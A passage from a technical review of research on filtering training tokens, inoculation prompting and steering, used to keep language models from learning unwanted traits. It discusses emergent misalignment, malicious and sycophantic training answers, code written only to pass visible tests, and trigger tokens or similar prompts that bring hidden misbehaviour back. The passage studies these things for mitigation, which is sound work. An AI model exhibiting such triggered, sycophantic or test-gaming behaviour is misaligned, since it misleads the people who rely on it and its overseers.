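|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Plain inner product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions | EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | Plain inner product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Functions with distractors | EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
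| Sorting rules | Plain inner product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Sorting rules | EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Averaging caused most of EK-FAC's failure with distractors. Keeping only the top ten scores raised its recall from 0.06 to 0.87 with the same cross-entropy gradients, so the gradients already contained the information. Text length was part of the problem, because an average divides by the number of tokens and so favours a 12-token distractor over a 240-token document. When Yu and colleagues summed all the log-odds scores instead of averaging them, the recall of the plain inner product rose from 0.05 to 0.85 without any token selection.

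The estimator explains why the plain inner product reached only 0.14 where EK-FAC reached 0.87, since both used cross-entropy gradients and the top ten scores and differed only in the curvature correction. Sindlinger and colleagues also found that uncorrected gradient similarity was the weakest of their three methods. K-FAC was best for grammar, and TrackStar, which also applies a correction, was best for facts. But TrackStar reached only 0.13 on the functions with distractors, even with log-odds and the top ten scores. Yu and colleagues suspect that it favours short texts because it divides by the length of the gradient. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the same step for their sentence fragments.

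The cause of the format effect is still uncertain. Averaging over a long text is an unlikely explanation, because Kim and colleagues measured the loss only on the answers, which were mostly very short. They also compared the gradients without a curvature correction, which may explain part of the effect. Such a correction gives less weight to directions in which many training gradients are large, and a common answer format could well produce such a direction. Repeating the comparison with EK-FAC, which includes this correction, would show how much of the effect comes from leaving it out.

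A confidently predicted fact still produces a small gradient, which log-odds can enlarge. The reversed Astrobia sentence is different because the model never has to predict the name from the office, and changing the score cannot add that prediction to the gradient. The lack of a curvature correction and dilution are unlikely to explain the result, since Grosse and colleagues already used EK-FAC and there was only one short sentence to score.

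## What happens when training tokens are masked, removed or added

Researchers can change how some of a text's tokens affect training instead of removing the whole text from the data. They can drop the loss for predicting a token, drop the loss and also hide the token from later predictions, or put extra tokens in front of the text. Then they train a model on the result and measure what it has learned.

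### Loss masking and removal

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train language models that know little about medicine but keep their other abilities. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, which models of this size are too weak to show. They treated medical tokens in two ways. *Loss masking*, which Grosse and colleagues also used to define target-token influence, leaves the tokens in the text but drops the loss for predicting them. *Removal* drops the same loss terms and also replaces every medical token with a placeholder, so the model cannot use the original tokens in later predictions.

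Suppose only "penicillin" counts as medical in the sentence "She had run out of penicillin, so Anna stayed home". Whether the word is masked or removed, the model does not learn to predict it after "out of". A masked word is still in the input when the model predicts "home", and the error on that prediction can still change how the model represents "penicillin". Removal takes the word out of the input as well. Masking therefore blocks only one of a token's three routes into the gradient, its role as a target, while removal blocks all three.

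Rathi and Radford first identified medical tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features of Gemma 2 9B, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs of medical content. They trained a small classifier on these labels. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or computer security. They filtered a large collection of educational web pages with this classifier and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered text.

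Filtering whole documents is less precise than filtering tokens. A document classifier marked 18 per cent of the documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical. Unmarked documents also contained medical tokens, and only about 23 per cent of all documents had none. Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters with many different filtering thresholds. For the same reduction in performance on medicine, token filtering reduced performance on biology less than document filtering did.

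They expressed the damage as a slowdown, by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth of the compute to match a model trained with token removal, and about one thirtieth to match one trained with document filtering. The slowdown grew with model size and depended on filtering early. In a test with loss masking, filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40 per cent of the way through training.

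Measuring loss on medical text favours these methods because masking acts on that same loss, so Rathi and Radford also tested the largest models on questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but their scores dropped at most slightly in biology and not at all in other subjects. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

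### What the medical tokens teach as context

Masking and removal drop the same loss terms, so differences between the resulting models come from what the models read during training. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. The model trained with removal needed about four times as much text as the one trained with masking. The masked model seems to have kept something that made medicine easier to relearn, possibly useful representations of medical tokens that it formed by using them as context for ordinary words. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility when they introduce the two methods.

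Classifier mistakes could also explain part of the gap. The classifier disagreed with the labels on about 11 per cent of tokens. If it flagged "pneumonia" but missed "penicillin" later in the same sentence, the masked model could still learn to predict "penicillin" from "pneumonia", which would remain visible. With removal, the model would see a placeholder instead of "pneumonia" when predicting "penicillin". Under either explanation, the medical context tokens affect what the model learns, but here they do so by helping it learn from a target that the filter missed.

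Removal and masking also had different effects when the researchers trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer other ones. After removal, a model refused held-out medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while after masking it refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal is easy to learn if the model only has to separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it has not. That would explain the masking result, since a masked model has processed medical tokens many times as context, so they stand out less.

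Both treatments require a list of the tokens that carry the unwanted content, and such a list is hard to make for a trait like overconfidence, which affects a whole answer. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B several traits by rewriting 5 per cent of its training data, then tried different methods of stopping the model from learning them. Filtering tokens blocked broad traits less reliably than the other methods, which included adding a prompt.

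### Adding a prompt that calls for the trait

Inoculation prompting keeps the unwanted text in the training data and in the loss, but adds context that makes the unwanted trait likely. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths problems whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and also showed them on unrelated requests. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out at test time, the model answered in English, often in capitals. With a prompt about capital letters instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

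The error signal may explain why. Suppose an answer begins with "LA" and the model considers only four words. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Next word | Probability without the prompt | Error without the prompt | Probability with the prompt | Error with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "THE" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "La" | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
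| "LA" (correct) | 0.02 | −0.98 | 0.04 | −0.96 |

The total push towards Spanish is the sum of the errors for the two Spanish words, with the sign reversed. It is 0.92 without the prompt and 0.06 with it. The push towards capitals, calculated the same way from the two capitalised words, is 0.96 without the prompt and 0.95 with it. The prompt therefore removes nearly all the push towards Spanish but almost none of the push towards capitals. In the earlier toy model, token A weakened learning by making the whole error signal shorter. Here the prompt changes the signal's direction and leaves its length about the same.

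The Spanish prompt also weakened the learning of capitals in GPT-4.1, but not in Qwen2.5-7B. Tan and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-7B as it trained with the Spanish prompt. The log-probability of capitalised English answers soon rose almost to zero, while that of lower-case Spanish answers levelled off early.

The method also works when only some of the examples contain the unwanted habit. A model trained on half Spanish and half French answers used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. When Tan and colleagues added the Spanish prompt to only the Spanish half, the model learned to answer in French.

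### Which prompts protect

If the prompt works by making the trait likely, a prompt unrelated to the trait should not help. Tan and colleagues tested this on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on other subjects. A prompt describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant largely prevented this, as did a longer prompt saying that the model's code often contained a subtle error. A placebo with nearly the same wording as the longer prompt, but no mention of errors, did not, and neither did a meaningless trigger string.

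They also created an association from scratch. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob", and then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers. "You are Bob" protected against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, while "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. A name with no inherent link to language can therefore act as an inoculation prompt if the model has already learned to associate it with a behaviour.

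Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a companion paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, asked whether prompts that bring out a trait more strongly before training also protect better against it. They compared many prompts, including neutral ones, in several tasks. The correlation was 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, 0.69 for insulting replies on Reddit, and 0.57 both for agreeing with a user's wrong answer and for code written only to pass the visible test. Their simple model of the process predicts such a relationship:

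$$\Delta T=k\,(T^*-T_s)$$

$T^*$ is the level of the trait in the training answers, and $T_s$ is the level the untrained model shows when given the prompt. Training with the prompt only has to add the difference, $T^* - T_s$. $\Delta T$ is the resulting change in the trait when the prompt is absent, and $k$ is the share of the learning that carries over. Suppose the training answers score 90, and the untrained model scores 80 with the prompt and 0 without it. If $k$ is 1, training with the prompt raises the model's unprompted score by 10 points, while training without the prompt would raise it by 90.

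The formula also predicts side effects. When Wichers and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 mini against playfulness, it failed to learn empathy from the same training answers, because asking for playfulness had already made the model's own answers more empathetic.

One result does not fit this formula. None of the prompts made the base model Qwen 2 7B write code that merely passed the visible test, so they should have given no protection, but they still reduced the habit after training. Qwen 2 7B had not been trained to follow instructions, but it may have learned to during fine-tuning, in which case the prompts would have started to work partway through. The exact wording can also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected against agreement with wrong answers much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

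### Shifting the Gradient

These experiments give only indirect evidence about the update, through the behaviour that results. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured the gradient directly in *Shifting the Gradient*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious answers, such as advice on how to manipulate people, and had another model score the fine-tuned model's answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. For each example, they drew an inoculation prompt at random from three that all called for malice. For comparison, they tested *preventative steering*, which adds a vector to the activations during training instead of adding a prompt.

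That vector is the trait direction, the average activation over evil answers minus the average over ordinary ones. Grant and colleagues also compared it with the training gradient. At layer 20 of 28, they calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, which backpropagation uses to compute the weight gradients. They then took the cosine between the trait direction and the direction in which this gradient pushes the activations. A positive cosine means that training pushes towards the trait.

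| Measure | No defence | Neutral prompts | Prompts calling for evil | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token on the evil answers, before training | 3.70 | 3.83 | 3.36 | 3.97 |
| Cosine with the trait direction, before training | 0.0122 | 0.0145 | 0.0023 | −0.0214 |
| Evil score after training | 91.7 | about 87 | 31.6 | 33.3 |

Prompts calling for evil made the answers less surprising and reduced the push towards the trait to nearly zero. Neutral prompts did neither and gave almost no protection. This is consistent with the prompt accounting for the trait, which leaves the model less of it to learn.

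However, the fall in loss is modest. The geometric mean of the token probabilities rose from about 2.5 to 3.5 per cent, so most of the text was still hard to predict. The probabilities of the words that express the malice may have changed more than the average, a question Grant and colleagues leave for later work.

Steering shows that protection does not require a lower loss. It protected about as well as the three prompts while raising the loss. For steering, there is an exact relation between the loss and the gradient. If steering adds $\epsilon v$ to the activation $h_t$ at every position, the chain rule gives

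$$\frac{dL}{d\epsilon}=\sum_t v^\top\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}$$

As $\epsilon$ grows from zero, the loss falls while training would push the activations further along $v$, and rises once training would push them back. In the experiment, the loss was lowest at $\epsilon=0.75$, and the average cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. The steering in the table used $\epsilon=2$, well past that point, so training pushed the activations back against the vector. A prompt changes the activations in many directions at once, so this relation does not show how a prompt protects.

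### Forcing the gradient component

To test whether the push along the trait direction causes the learning, Grant and colleagues changed it directly at every layer and every token during one pass through the data, without a prompt or steering. Ordinary training on the evil answers gave a score of 90.0. Forcing the push to point away from the trait lowered the score to 0.5, and forcing it towards the trait raised the score to 96.1. On harmless answers, ordinary training gave a score of 0.0, and forcing the push towards the trait gave 97.7. The same changes along a random direction had almost no effect.

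The direction of this component can therefore determine whether the model learns the trait. But the inoculation prompts brought the component close to zero rather than reversing it, and when Grant and colleagues set it to exactly zero without a prompt, the model still scored 89.6. In a model trained with an inoculation prompt, removing the component only changed the score from 1.2 to 1.1. The shift they measured for prompts is therefore a sign that the update has changed, but it cannot be what protects the model. For steering, removing the component raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2, so the component accounts for part of the protection in that case.

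Forcing the model towards the trait also lowered the coherence of its answers from 89.4 to 31.0, and continuing either kind of forcing beyond one pass made its output collapse. Because of this damage, the experiment is poor evidence of the effect's size, though it is still good evidence of its direction.

Comparisons between models and between sets of prompts also show that the gradient measurement at the start of training does not capture what makes one fixed prompt so effective. With Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt shifted the gradient less than steering did but protected far better, with a trait score of 0.9 against 55.8 for steering. On a dataset of sycophantic answers, single prompts held the trait to an average score of 5.6, while drawing from sets of three to five prompts gave scores of 41.1 to 79.5, even though the cosines for the sets lay within the range for single prompts.

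### Learning the trait but tying it to the prompt

A rival explanation is that the model does learn the trait but ties it to the training prompt, so the trait does not appear without that prompt. This is plausible because a training step mainly affects inputs similar to those it trained on, and a prompt changes the inputs at every later position. A large update can therefore have little effect on text without the prompt.

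The simplest form of this explanation predicts that any fixed prompt will protect the model, but tests of irrelevant prompts count against it. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, models trained with a single neutral or random prompt kept 95 to 97 per cent of the evil score. If the model tied what it learned to the prompt, training would change its behaviour much more with the prompt than without it, and $k$ in Wichers and colleagues' formula would be small. In 32 measurements on GPT-4.1 mini, $k$ was mostly close to 1, but the measurements involved mild traits such as brevity and optimism, so the result may not apply to malice.

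Other results are hard to explain without some tying. Grant and colleagues trained and tested their models with the same short system prompt, which said only that the model was a chatbot. When they tested the inoculated model with a different system prompt, its evil score fell from 31.6 to 1.2, while the score of the model without a defence fell by only 6.7 points. Much of the evil that remained after inoculation therefore depended on a harmless sentence that was present throughout training.

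They also rewrote the evil answers in capital letters and trained with one fixed prompt that mentioned only the capitals. The model's evil score was 18 per cent of what it would have been without a prompt. The prompt does not ask for malice, so it should not have explained the malice in the answers. Grant and colleagues note that tying would produce this pattern, because a prompt that accounts for part of what the model would learn from the data may keep it from learning most of the rest. Tying would also help explain why one fixed prompt protects better than a changing set, since a fixed prompt is a more consistent cue.

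The evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. A prompt gives little protection unless it makes some feature of the training answers more likely. When it does, the model may also associate other features of those answers with the prompt.

### When the behaviour comes back

If training ties a trait to a prompt, the trait should return when the prompt is used again. Africa and Holmes (2026) tested this in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* by training three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters to give reckless advice on subjects such as extreme sports. They used inoculation prompts that described this advice in plain English, and mixed clean examples into the training data. After training, they restored the prompt or a close variant and asked open questions on other subjects. Where the test was informative, 12 to 32 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

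They then replaced the English prompt with a new token that no user could type. Before fine-tuning, they trained the token's embedding to represent the unwanted trait while keeping the rest of the model fixed. They deleted the token after fine-tuning. Typing the English description then produced misaligned answers at most 8 per cent of the time. For Qwen on extreme sports, the rate fell from 32 to 0.1 per cent.

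The trait had not completely disappeared. The researchers used access to the weights to search for system prompts that would bring it back. They recovered it nearly as strongly as after English inoculation in Gemma and about half as strongly in OLMo, but did not recover it in Qwen. They conclude that the method hides the behaviour by making the inputs that trigger it hard to find. The method also failed on two other traits, insulting replies and agreement with a user's wrong answers.

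A prompt can trigger trained behaviour even if it only resembles the training prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AI systems misbehave when a special token is present and behave well otherwise. It then trained the model on risky advice with that token in the system prompt. Without the token, the model gave risky advice in 21 per cent of test answers, compared with 49 per cent for a model trained with the same system prompts but without the documents. The documents had given the token a meaning, much as the first stage of training had done for "You are Bob". But when the token was missing, prompts that resembled the training prompts still increased misalignment. The method also did not work reliably on models with 30 and 550 billion parameters.

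A prompt's resemblance to the inoculation prompt may matter more than its meaning. Africa and Holmes cite a finding by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) that sentences similar in form to an inoculation prompt can bring misalignment back even when they mean the opposite. In their first experiments, Tan and colleagues had similarly found that system prompts about code security still brought out broad misalignment in inoculated models, although none asked for it.

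Even if the unwanted behaviour returns under the original prompt, training may not have tied it to that prompt, because a model that follows instructions might misbehave on request without any training on bad examples. A better test is to compare the model with one trained on the same examples without inoculation. Wichers and colleagues did this for six models. Inoculation increased obedience to requests for the unwanted behaviour in two of them, and in the other four it either reduced obedience or made no clear difference. Whether inoculation ties the behaviour to the prompt therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

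### Training on all tokens or only on the response

A training conversation contains the user's message as well as the response, and a developer can compute the loss on all of it or only on the response. Computing the loss on all tokens also trains the model to predict the user's message and the inoculation prompt. Otherwise, they serve only as context, as masked medical tokens do. Grant and colleagues trained on all tokens, while the fine-tuning service that Tan and colleagues used for GPT-4.1 trains only on the response.

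Grant and colleagues tested whether this choice affected their results by training models on the evil answers in capitals under both conditions. They also trained models on these answers with Tan and colleagues' full recipe for smaller open models, which uses the response only, a learning rate ten times as high, one pass through the data instead of three, and fewer trainable weights. Each cell shows how much of the evil score and the capitals remained, as percentages of their levels without a prompt.

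| Prompt during training | All tokens (evil / capitals) | Response only (evil / capitals) | Tan and colleagues' recipe (evil / capitals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt calling for evil | 2 / 2 | 1 / 3 | 10 / 39 |
| Three prompts calling for evil | 35 / 51 | 39 / 63 | not tested |
| One prompt calling for capitals | 18 / 2 | 26 / 2 | 79 / 1 |
| Three prompts calling for capitals | 80 / 1 | 85 / 1 | not tested |
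| One neutral prompt | 97 / 98 | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Restricting the loss to the response made the prompts slightly more selective, but the number of prompts and the rest of the training recipe affected selectivity far more. The prompt about capitals blocked most of the evil in one recipe but only about a fifth in another. This difference between recipes may explain why Tan and colleagues could separate two habits with a single prompt, while Grant and colleagues found that one prompt suppressed both.

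The choice of loss mattered more on other data. When Grant and colleagues used translated Spanish answers in capitals, restricting the loss to the response was enough for the model to learn 92 per cent of the capitalisation despite the Spanish prompt. With Spanish answers the model had written itself, it needed the full recipe to reach 58 per cent. The length of training also changed the results. With three prompts calling for evil and the loss on all tokens, the model kept 9 per cent of the capitals after one pass through the data and 51 per cent after three.
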